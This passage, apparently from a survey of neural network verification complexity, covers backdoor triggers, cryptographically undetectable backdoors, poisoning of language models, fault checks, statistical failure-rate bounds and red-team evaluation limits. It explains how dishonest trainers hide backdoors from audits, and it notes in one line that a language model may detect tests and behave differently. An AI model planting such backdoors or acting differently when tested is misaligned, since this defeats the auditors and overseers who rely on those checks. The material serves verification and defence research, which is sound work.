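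ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is always 0, the output is 0 for every t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Checking monotonicity is therefore at least as hard as showing that a 3SAT formula is unsatisfiable.

A privacy question has the same complexity. Suppose a company publishes a score and someone tries to work out the input behind it. Wurm asks whether all inputs with scores in a given range lie within a distance δ of each other. If they do, the score reveals the input to within δ, which is bad for privacy. The hardness proof relies on score ranges that no input reaches, so it leaves open whether the question is hard for scores the network can actually produce.

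### Allowing small differences

Exact non-interference is a poor specification for a trained network. Suppose a network computes 0.8 × income + 0.0001 × secret, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The secret changes the score by at most 0.0001, but the network still fails the specification. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, training will rarely reduce its effect to exactly zero, so almost every network fails and an auditor learns very little from the result.

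One remedy is to let the scores of two applicants with the same public features differ by up to δ. This adds no quantifier, so the problem stays in co-NP. Individual fairness, which requires similar applicants to get similar scores, is also a first-level property. Wurm treats it as a form of robustness.

Wurm considers a different tolerant specification, which compares two whole groups, more useful. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model's outputs reveal whose records were in its training data, but there is no natural way to pair those people with people outside it. The specification requires every member of each group to have a member of the other group whose output is within δ of their own. If one group's scores fill the range from 0.20 to 0.80 and the other's fill 0.21 to 0.80, the groups pass with δ = 0.01.

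This adds one more quantifier alternation because the partner can depend on the person. A violation is a person with no partner in the other group. A verifier has to search that whole group to confirm one, so a counterexample is no longer quick to check. Wurm conjectures that the problem is Π₂ᴾ-complete but proves only the upper bound.

The group comparison ignores how common each score is, so Wurm overstates it by describing it as a guarantee that nobody who sees only the output can separate the groups by more than δ. Two groups can cover the same range of scores even if 90% of one group scores above 0.7 and 90% of the other scores below 0.3. An observer could then often guess a person's group from the score. Ruling this out requires a specification about proportions, which leads to counting problems.

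### Rules extracted from a network

People also write specifications after training, as explanations. Rule-extraction algorithms summarise a network as rules of the form "if the input is like this, the output is like that". Many of these algorithms use random samples and approximations, so their rules may be wrong. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) compares four languages for such rules.

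| Rule language | Example |
|---|---|
| Propositional: limits on single values | If income is above 50,000 and debt is below 10,000, the score is at least 0.7 |
| Oblique: limits on weighted sums | If income is more than twice the debt, "approve" scores higher than "reject" |
| M-of-N: counts of conditions | If at least two of these three conditions hold, the score is at least 0.7 |
| Monotonicity | If income rises and nothing else changes, the score does not fall |

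Checking whether a ReLU network obeys a rule is co-NP-complete in all four languages. The second language includes the first, and the third includes the second. The problem is already hard for propositional rules, and it stays in co-NP for M-of-N rules because the certificate for a violation needs only the activation pattern and a list of which conditions hold. An engineer can therefore move from limits on single values to weighted sums and counts without leaving co-NP.

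A set of rules is consistent if at least one network could obey all of them. Monotonicity rules are always consistent, because a network with a constant output obeys every such rule. For the other three languages, checking consistency is co-NP-hard. Wurm's proof uses one rule that requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and others that require it to equal the truth value of a 3SAT formula at every input made of 0s and 1s. A network can obey all of these rules only if the formula is never true. The proof gives only a lower bound, and Wurm leaves open whether checking consistency for M-of-N rules is in Σ₂ᴾ.

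These languages also have a limit that more computing power cannot remove. In the first three, the "if" part mentions only inputs and the "then" part only outputs, so no rule can express that the score equals income divided by 100,000. Wurm proves that a finite set of such rules can determine a ReLU network's output on every input only if that output is constant. If the output is not constant, there is a region where it varies but each rule's "if" part either holds throughout or fails throughout. Changing the function slightly there, using only output values it already takes in that region, gives a different network that satisfies the same rules.

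### Searching for a backdoor trigger

A backdoored network behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. Attackers can plant one by adding training images that show the sticker and carry the wrong label. Wurm specifies the presence of a trigger as follows:

there exists a patch τ such that, for all images x, the network puts x with τ pasted onto it in class j.

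The patch's position and the target class j are fixed in the question, and each pixel in the patch can take finitely many values. Even a 3-by-3-pixel patch with 256 grey levels has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible versions.

This formula describes what a patch does but not how the network came to respond to it. A patch that covers most of the image may force a class even in a network trained without a backdoor. A planted sticker that works on 99% of images does not satisfy the formula, which requires success on all of them. In 2022, Long Pham and Jun Sun built a verifier that instead tries to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a chosen success rate.

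Checking whether a given patch is a trigger is an ordinary input-output verification problem, so deciding whether a trigger exists is in Σ₂ᴾ. To prove the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete, Wurm reduces a two-player version of 3SAT to it. The first player sets some of the variables and wins if the second player cannot set the rest so that every clause is true. The network has one input per variable and counts the true clauses. The patch covers the first player's variables and may contain only 0s and 1s. The network outputs the target class when the count is below m − ½, where m is the number of clauses, so a patch is a trigger exactly when it is a winning move for the first player.

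Suppose the two clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", with u in the patch and v outside it. If the patch sets u to 0, v can make only one clause true, so the count of true clauses is at most 1. This is below 1.5, so the patch is a trigger. If the patch sets u to 1, both clauses are true and the target class loses. Wurm designs the network so that a fractional value of v never gives a higher count than the 0 or 1 it rounds to.

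It follows that no scanner can find every trigger using a modest number of robustness checks. One such check can establish whether a given patch works on all images. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time apart from such checks belong to a class called Δ₂ᴾ, even if the algorithm chooses each check based on earlier answers. If every trigger question could be settled this way, Σ₂ᴾ would lie inside Δ₂ᴾ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse therefore search heuristically through candidate triggers and may miss some.

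### A false trigger at ½

The hardness proof needs the finite list of pixel values. For an input z that stands for the variable u, the network computes the truth value of "u" as 2(z − ½) and that of "not u" as 2(½ − z), and clips both to between 0 and 1. A clause's value is the sum of the values of its parts, capped at 1, and the target class wins if a formula's only clause has a value below ½. The clause "u or not u or u" is true whatever u is, but at z = ½ all its parts have value 0, so the target class wins.

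| Patch value z | "u" | "not u" | Clause | Target class wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This network has no trigger if every patch entry must be 0 or 1, but if entries can be any real number, a value of ½ makes both "u" and "not u" false and forces the target class. The proof therefore does not work for real-valued patches, and nobody knows whether the problem is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete in that case.

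Some detection methods reconstruct triggers by gradient descent, which treats pixel values as continuous. These methods often find triggers that nobody planted, and Wurm suggests that values like the ½ in this example may be one cause. This is plausible but untested, since the paper has no experiments and the example uses a network designed for the purpose. Real images usually have 256 levels per colour, so the gaps between permitted values are much smaller than in the example.

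### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The trigger result concerns the hardest networks a scanner could be given. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead examines how well a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

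One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank's tests will not reveal the change. An expert who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. A search for a single patch that works on all inputs would miss this backdoor, because a signature that is valid for one application is not valid for others.

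A second construction hides a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain lattice and graph problems, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. This backdoor is easier to copy because the attacker adds the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after can work out the change and reuse it.

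These backdoors also limit robustness verification. Suppose the honest training method produces networks that small input changes cannot fool. For every input, some small change fools a backdoored network, but no efficient test can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored networks, so an efficient one must also fail to certify nearly all the honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two.

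The cryptographic result and the Σ₂ᴾ-completeness result do not imply each other. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on unproven assumptions to rule out efficient detection for networks produced in a particular way. Wurm's theorem needs no such assumption, but it concerns only the worst case, so most trigger questions could still be easy to answer.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the cryptographic approach to deeper networks by hiding a backdoor in a random first layer that compresses the input. The method requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input a lot while barely changing the output. The weights follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, so even unlimited computing power is of little help in telling them apart.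 Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. Honest and backdoored networks would therefore both violate a specification that forbids such pairs. They differ in what the trainer knows, which a formula about the network cannot express.

An attacker who can only supply mislabelled training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training which installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn that rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attack and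 the reconstruction began to succeed together, and when the key made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to obtain.

Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. The bank can average the classifier's answers over random changes to each application. This neutralises a backdoor if the random changes are larger than the attacker's, but changes that are too large make the answers less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that users can weaken or remove some undetectable backdoors if the correct answers have a suitable structure. For instance, if the correct answer is a linear function f with no constant term, a user can compute f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r, so the network never receives the input x that the attacker prepared.

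### Faults in the weights

The checks described so far treat the weights as fixed. In a real device, radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that holds them, and analog chips store each weight only approximately. A fault check determines whether any combination of permitted weights and input produces a forbidden output.

A network with two edges shows what changes when the weights can vary. Suppose an input x passes through an edge with weight a, a unit that leaves its value unchanged, and an edge with weight b. The output is a × b × x, which is linear in x if a and b are fixed. Now suppose x is fixed at 1, both weights can vary between 0.8 and 1.25, and we want to know which weights make the output exactly 1. One solution is a = 0.8 and b = 1.25, and another is the reverse. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 1.025 and the output is about 1.05. If the constraints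 were linear, the halfway point would also be a solution, so linear programming cannot answer this question even though the network has no ReLU units.

If both edges use the same stored weight w, the output is w². If the output must be 2 and w must be between 1.4 and 1.5, the only solution is w = √2, which is irrational. The argument that ordinary verification is in NP relies on every solvable case having a solution with reasonably few digits, and this case has no such solution.

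Wurm uses such products to encode systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a × b = 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers is ∃R-complete. Each variable becomes a weight on an edge from an input fixed at 1. For a × b = 1, the network uses an extra weight q on two edges. One edge multiplies a by q and the other outputs q, so the specification can require q = b and q × a = 1. For a + b = c, a linear condition on the outputs is enough.

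The fault check is therefore ∃R-complete even for networks made only of identity units, which a single linear program can check when the weights are fixed. Counting quantifiers no longer places the problem in the polynomial hierarchy. More precise hardware would not lower this complexity, because the problem stays ∃R-complete even when the permitted variation shrinks as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights. Many complete verifiers translate a network into linear constraints with some yes/no variables. Unless ∃R equals NP, they could not do this for uncertain weights with a translation of polynomial size.

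The proof requires some weights to serve two edges. That is realistic for convolutional layers, which reuse each weight many times. The complexity is unknown when every weight serves only one edge, and also when only one weight can be faulty. For the opposite question, whether a network stays safe under all permitted weights, Wurm proves ∀R-completeness for ReLU networks but only an upper bound for identity networks.

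The result fits analog chips better than digital memory. If each weight can take only finitely many listed values, as with bit flips, a certificate can list the faulty values and the activation pattern, so the fault check is back in NP. The same distinction matters for repairing a network by changing a few weights. That problem is in Σ₂ᴾ when the new values come from a finite list, but the known upper bound for arbitrary real values is a class above ∃R.

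Sound but incomplete methods can still handle continuous variation. If a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output of the two-edge network lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so it never exceeds 1.3. For larger networks, such ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Engineers mostly protect stored weights with redundant copies and error-correcting codes instead.

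## Checking how often a network fails

A network breaks the rule "this network never gives unsafe advice" whether it fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. Many requirements instead set limits on proportions. An engineer may accept at most one unsafe output per million inputs, and a regulator may require a lender to approve two groups of applicants at similar rates. Checking such a limit exactly means counting violations, which is harder than finding one, but estimating the proportion from random tests is often easy.

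### Counting violations

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define a network's violation rate as the number of inputs that break a property divided by the number the property covers. They round inputs to a fixed number of digits so that both counts are finite. In their example, a small network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative number. With two decimal places there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 input pairs, and 8,951 of them break the property, so the violation rate is 87.7%. An ordinary verifier would report only one of these violations.

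Counting the inputs that violate a specification is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a violation exists exactly when the count is above zero. It can be much harder. Suppose each of a network's inputs is either on or off, and the network adds up the weights of those that are on. The total must not exceed a limit. We can check whether any combination of inputs exceeds the limit by switching on only those with positive weights and comparing the total with the limit. But counting the combinations that exceed it is #P-complete if the weights can have many digits, even though the network has no ReLU units.

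Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete for ReLU networks. They reuse the translation from 3SAT, but also require each satisfying assignment to correspond to exactly one violating input, so that the two counts agree. Sälzer and Lange's repaired version meets this requirement because it forces every input to be 0 or 1.

Checking only whether the rate is below some limit is still hard, because repeated checks with different limits are enough to find the exact count. For a network with 96 yes/no inputs, binary search finds that count with fewer than 100 questions of the form "are there more than k violations?"

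### Approximate counting

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, introduced NPAQ, a tool whose count is probably close to the exact one. It handles binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units output one of two values. NPAQ translates the network and the property into a Boolean formula and uses a random hash function to divide the formula's solutions into buckets of roughly equal size. A SAT solver lists the solutions in one bucket, and NPAQ multiplies that total by the number of buckets. With 1,024 buckets and 50 solutions in the one it checks, the estimate is 51,200. The computationally hard steps are all ordinary SAT queries, so with a good SAT solver, approximate counting need not be much harder than finding a single violation.

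The result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Baluta and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, or a factor of 1.8 with at least 80% probability. They tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours each. One question was how many ways of flipping five pixels in a 10-by-10 black-and-white image of a digit change the network's answer. There are 75 million ways to choose the pixels, and for one network an average of about 17 million changed the answer. Reducing ε to 0.1 raised the time for one fairness question from 20 minutes to nearly nine hours, and the estimate hardly changed.

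Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter of unsafe inputs for ordinary ReLU networks. It keeps halving the input range until an ordinary verifier can show that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The counter took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and it did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, samples some violations, cuts the range so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until it can count the violations in the remaining range exactly, then doubles that count once for every cut. The answer is correct on average, but a single run can be far off. To get a lower bound, the method scales each answer down slightly and takes the smallest from 350 runs. Each scaled answer exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2⁻⁰·⁰², or 98.6%.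 The smallest is too high only if all 350 are, which has a probability below 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to safe inputs gives an upper bound. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, this took about four hours per network and placed the violation rate of one network between 2.35% and 5.22%.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

Newer tools are faster, and some give bounds that hold with certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input space into boxes and uses the bounding methods of ordinary verifiers to show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 90% and the unsafe ones 2%, the failure rate is between 2% and 10%. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows this range.

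The table compares their tool, PV, with two others on property 2 of ACAS Xu, for inputs chosen uniformly at random. ProVe_SLR counts exactly. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which treats a region as safe if all the random points it tests there are safe, so its bound holds only with a chosen confidence.

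| Network | ProVe_SLR: exact rate | PV: certain bounds after 1 hour | ε-ProVe: upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

Certainty takes a lot of computation here. By comparison, running 100,000 random inputs through the first network would take a desktop computer about a second and would estimate the 1.43% rate to within about 0.07 percentage points at 95% confidence. ε-ProVe takes longer because it also identifies which regions are safe.

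Methods that divide the input space work less well as the number of inputs grows. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which it finds by sampling. For ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the upper and lower bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap was 8 to 65 points.

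*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLU units instead, as leading yes-or-no verifiers do, so it can handle images with 3,072 input values. Wang and Tsiotras tested whether a network keeps its answer with at least 95% probability when random noise disturbs the image, and allowed two minutes per case. *BaB-prob* settled every case for a CIFAR-10 image classifier with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, but only a third of the cases for one of the convolutional networks. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it settled 48% of cases and PV settled 92%. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation estimates the probability of each piece by sampling, so its verdicts hold with a confidence level that is nearly always above 99.99%.

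A 95% threshold is far from a limit of one failure in a million. Even the narrowest range in the table, 0.21 percentage points, is about 2,000 times that limit.

### How many clean tests are enough

Sampling requires only that testers can run the system and recognise a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

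p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of clean tests needed for common limits: 29 for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of one in a million takes just under three million clean tests, or about 35 days on one machine at a second per test. If one test fails, the same limit requires about 4.7 million tests in total.

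Testers have to fix n in advance for these figures to hold. If they keep checking the results and stop as soon as the bound is low enough, they will certify bad systems too often. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a failure not seen before. This bound remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop once it is low enough. Systems that fail at close to the maximum allowed rate need the most testing. *CORE-RL* (2026) finds that 45 runs without a failure can be enough to certify, with 90% confidence, that a reinforcement-learning agent fails at most 5% of the time, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

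None of these numbers depends on the size of the network. A limit on the failure rate is more expressive than a yes-or-no property, because "no violations" is the special case where the limit is zero, and this makes it harder to check exactly. But a limit above zero permits some rare failures, which are the ones sampling tends to miss. Sampling loses this advantage as the limit approaches zero. If exactly one setting of 96 yes/no inputs causes a failure, the rate is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸, and random tests will almost never find it.

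About 18,500 samples are enough to estimate any failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. NPAQ gives a stronger guarantee. Its estimate is within a given factor of the true rate, so it is zero exactly when no violation exists. Baluta and colleagues point out that if sampling could always achieve this in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

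*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks for language models. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so it can at best bound the rate of harmful answers at about 0.6%. Kaur also compares a model that has a given harm rate with a safer one that has half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run, with no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by 14. A run with one harmful answer would still multiply them by about 7, because the less safe model would give about five on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as the upper limit of what is feasible, a clean run cannot double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

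### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity, a common form of group fairness, compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines it as a limit on the difference between the two rates, while Boetius and colleagues use their ratio, with 0.8 as a common minimum. The two measures can rank the same cases differently. Approval rates of 50% and 42% differ by eight points but have a ratio of 0.84, whereas rates of 3% and 2% differ by one point but have a ratio of 0.67.

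Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity. A lender can satisfy its simple version, which changes only the protected attribute, by withholding that attribute from the network. Approval rates may still differ widely between groups, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can correlate with group membership. Whether the rates differ depends on the population as well as the network, so a specification of demographic parity has to include a distribution of applicants.

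PV can prove parity by bounding each group's approval rate. If the disadvantaged group's rate is between 24% and 26% and the other group's is between 28% and 30%, the ratio is at least 24/30 = 0.8. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They fitted a probability distribution to the data to model the population. PV handled up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes, but with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it exceeded the one-hour limit. Making the network larger had little effect. With four variables, PV had no difficulty even with networks of 10,000 units.

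An auditor can also sample applicants and measure the gap. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) analyses an audit that estimates each group's rate to within a margin δ. If the permitted gap is t, a model whose true gap is at most t passes with high probability, and a model that passes has a true gap that is very probably at most t + 4δ. With a permitted gap of five percentage points and a margin of one, a model that passes could therefore have a gap of up to nine points, and very probably no more. The smaller group determines how large the sample must be. Estimating its rate to within one point takes about 18,500 people from that group, so if it makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor must sample about 920,000 applicants or sample the group separately.

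### Unfamiliar inputs and attackers

The 3/n bound assumes that testers draw inputs independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. Suppose a system passes three million tests, but the tests omit a kind of input that makes up 1% of use. The system could fail on all of those inputs, so the bound on its overall failure rate is just over 1%, about 10,000 times the one in a million that 3/n gives. Repetition also weakens the bound. If testers generate three million prompts from 1,000 templates, and the template alone determines whether the system fails, they have only 1,000 independent tests and a bound of 0.3%. Kaur adds that a language model may detect a test and behave differently, in which case even realistic prompts do not represent ordinary use.

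The bound also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. If one random input in a million makes a system fail, an attacker with a copy of the system needs about a million tries on average to find such an input, and can then submit it every time. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor is an extreme case, because anyone with the key can trigger it at will. Against an attacker, the relevant specification is again the yes-or-no property that no input available to the attacker causes a failure.

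Testers can search for failures as an attacker would, but finding none is informative only if the search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and failed against a safe one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search is then as informative as about 4,400 clean random prompts that test for a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the search succeeded against 90% of both, a failed search would provide no evidence. A failed search also gives no bound on what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

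Developers' reports often leave out information needed to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports of zero or near-zero failures and finds that they count different things. An OpenAI result concerns repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as n in the 3/n formula. Some reports give a rate of 0% without the number of trials or the rounding rule. Failures may still have occurred in those cases, since four failures in 10,000 trials round to 0.0%.

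## Sigmoid, quantised, recurrent and transformer networks

Even a very simple specification can become harder to check when the network changes. For feed-forward ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input pushes the output past a limit. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always answer the same question for certain networks with smooth units. For recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always answer it, and for some transformers, answering it may take exponential memory. All these questions become decidable, though still not easy, when every number is limited to a fixed number of bits.

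### Smooth units and Tarski's problem

Many networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape but ranges from −1 to 1. Neither is piecewise linear, so a verifier can't reduce the problem to a list of linear programs by fixing activation patterns.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the verification of such networks to an old question in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, inequalities and quantifiers. He asked whether this remains true if the statements can also use the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true.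 Bollig still lists the question as open in 2026.

Isac and colleagues consider networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common unit called NLReLU, which outputs ln(1 + max(0, x)). They prove that an algorithm for exactly verifying all such networks exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction of the proof translates the networks into arithmetic with the exponential function. For example, the condition y = σ(x) becomes y × (1 + eˣ) = eˣ. An algorithm for that arithmetic could therefore also verify networks.

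The other half has to build the exponential function and multiplication out of network units and linear conditions. A query can use a unit in reverse, because the condition σ(a) = x determines a once x is known. For x between 0 and 1, this gives

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x),

2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x),

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

The first line minus the second plus the third equals ln x. At x = 0.5 the three values are about 0, 1.099 and 0.405, and the unrounded values give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) alone equals ln x.

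A formula that can express the logarithm can also express the exponential function, since y = eˣ means the same as ln y = x. It can express multiplication too, because for positive numbers c = a × b exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c, and the formula can treat negative numbers as separate cases. A query about a network with fixed weights can therefore multiply variables, whereas before it could only add and scale them.

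Statements in Tarski's problem may alternate "for all" and "there exists", whereas a verification query only tests whether a suitable input exists. Isac and colleagues close this gap with another theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, which reduces Tarski's problem to statements about the bounded function e^(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite any such statement using only "there exists".

The equivalence shows that settling whether verification is decidable is as hard as settling Tarski's question, not that verification is undecidable. It also depends on NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, a positive answer to Tarski's question would yield a verification algorithm, but one could exist even if the answer is negative. Earlier work gave an algorithm for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

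The difficulty arises when a network's greatest output exactly equals the limit. A computer can calculate eˣ to any number of digits, so if the two values differ, it can eventually tell which is larger, but no finite number of digits can prove that they are equal. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks if the verifier may be wrong by a small margin, which puts it in the same class as the ReLU problem. Engineers can usually accept such a margin, so Tarski's question matters less in practice than in theory.

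Isac and colleagues also show how to move a specification into the network. Suppose two outputs, y₁ and y₂, must both be at least 0. Adding a few units gives the single output

−ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂),

which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. "Not" needs one extra input ε, restricted to positive values. The condition y < 0 then becomes −y − ε ≥ 0 for some ε. Repeating these steps turns any combination of linear conditions on the outputs into the question of whether one output can reach 0. The network grows only in proportion to the length of the specification, so a specification language limited to that one question loses nothing, and the verifier gains nothing from the simpler language.

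### Quantised networks

Phones, cars and other devices often run quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, commonly 4 to 8. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a typical layer, which adds up weighted whole numbers, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to a permitted range. With a divisor of 8 and a range of 0 to 7, a sum of 45 becomes 5 and a sum of 100 becomes 7. This rounding can also invalidate a proof about the exact network.

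Verifying a quantised network is still NP-hard, even though the network has only finitely many inputs and a verifier could try them all. This is because the network that encodes a 3SAT formula uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1 and needs few bits for its sums, so it works just as well in low-precision arithmetic.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) work out how the complexity of verification depends on the specification language and on how the problem describes the arithmetic. They compare linear specifications with bit-level ones, which can combine the bits of inputs and outputs using "and", "or", "not" and equality. For example, a bit-level specification can require an output to be even by setting its last bit to 0. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot express this, because they would also permit the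 odd numbers between any two even numbers they allow.

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a violation exists.

| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights are already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The question sets the width, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The question sets the width, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
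| The question sets the width, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

In the first row, the violating input is a short certificate because its numbers have as many bits as the weights. In the other rows, the question contains a network with exact fractions and a bit width to use, such as 1,000,000. That width takes only seven digits to write, but a single input then has a million bits, so the certificate can be exponentially longer than the question.

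Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard in this setting. Their proof uses the bits of a very wide number to represent many cases at once. For example, in the statement "for all u there is a v such that exactly one of u and v is true", the two possible values of u form the bit string 01. The corresponding choices of v form a second string, and the correct one is 10. Applied bit by bit, the formula "(u or v) and not (u and v)" gives 11, which confirms both cases in one step. With k "for all" variables, the strings have 2ᵏ bits. Small parts of the network output the fixed strings for those variables and ensure that each "there exists" choice depends only on the variables before it.

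With 20 "for all" variables, this takes numbers of 1,048,576 bits. No device runs a network in such arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about 8-bit networks. Henzinger and colleagues read it as showing that quantisation makes verification harder, whereas Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer specification language. The table suggests that the increase requires both bit-level specifications and a width given as part of the question. Verification stays in NP for bit-level specifications if the weights are already quantised and, according to Alsmann and colleagues, for linear specifications even if the width is part of the question.

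The proof for linear specifications has a gap. It relies on the fact that a solvable linear program has a solution with few digits, but rounding can rule out that solution. In million-bit arithmetic, for example, the only number that satisfies "x equals 1/3, rounded" takes a million bits to write out. The proof does not show how to keep the certificate short in such cases.

The new upper bounds for bit-level specifications come from automata that read all the numbers one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. Adding two numbers this way requires remembering only the carry. For fixed-point arithmetic, the automaton therefore only has to store its position, the carries, some information about rounding, and a guess about which units are on. This information fits in polynomial memory even if the numbers have a million bits, so the problem is in PSPACE.

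Floating-point addition must first align the two numbers. If one number is 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the other, the automaton must store thousands of bits before it can add them. The shift needed to align them is bounded if the exponent has a constant width, as in bf16 and fp32, both of which have 8 exponent bits. For general floating-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues obtain only the NEXPTIME upper bound, by guessing the whole input. They leave open whether the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

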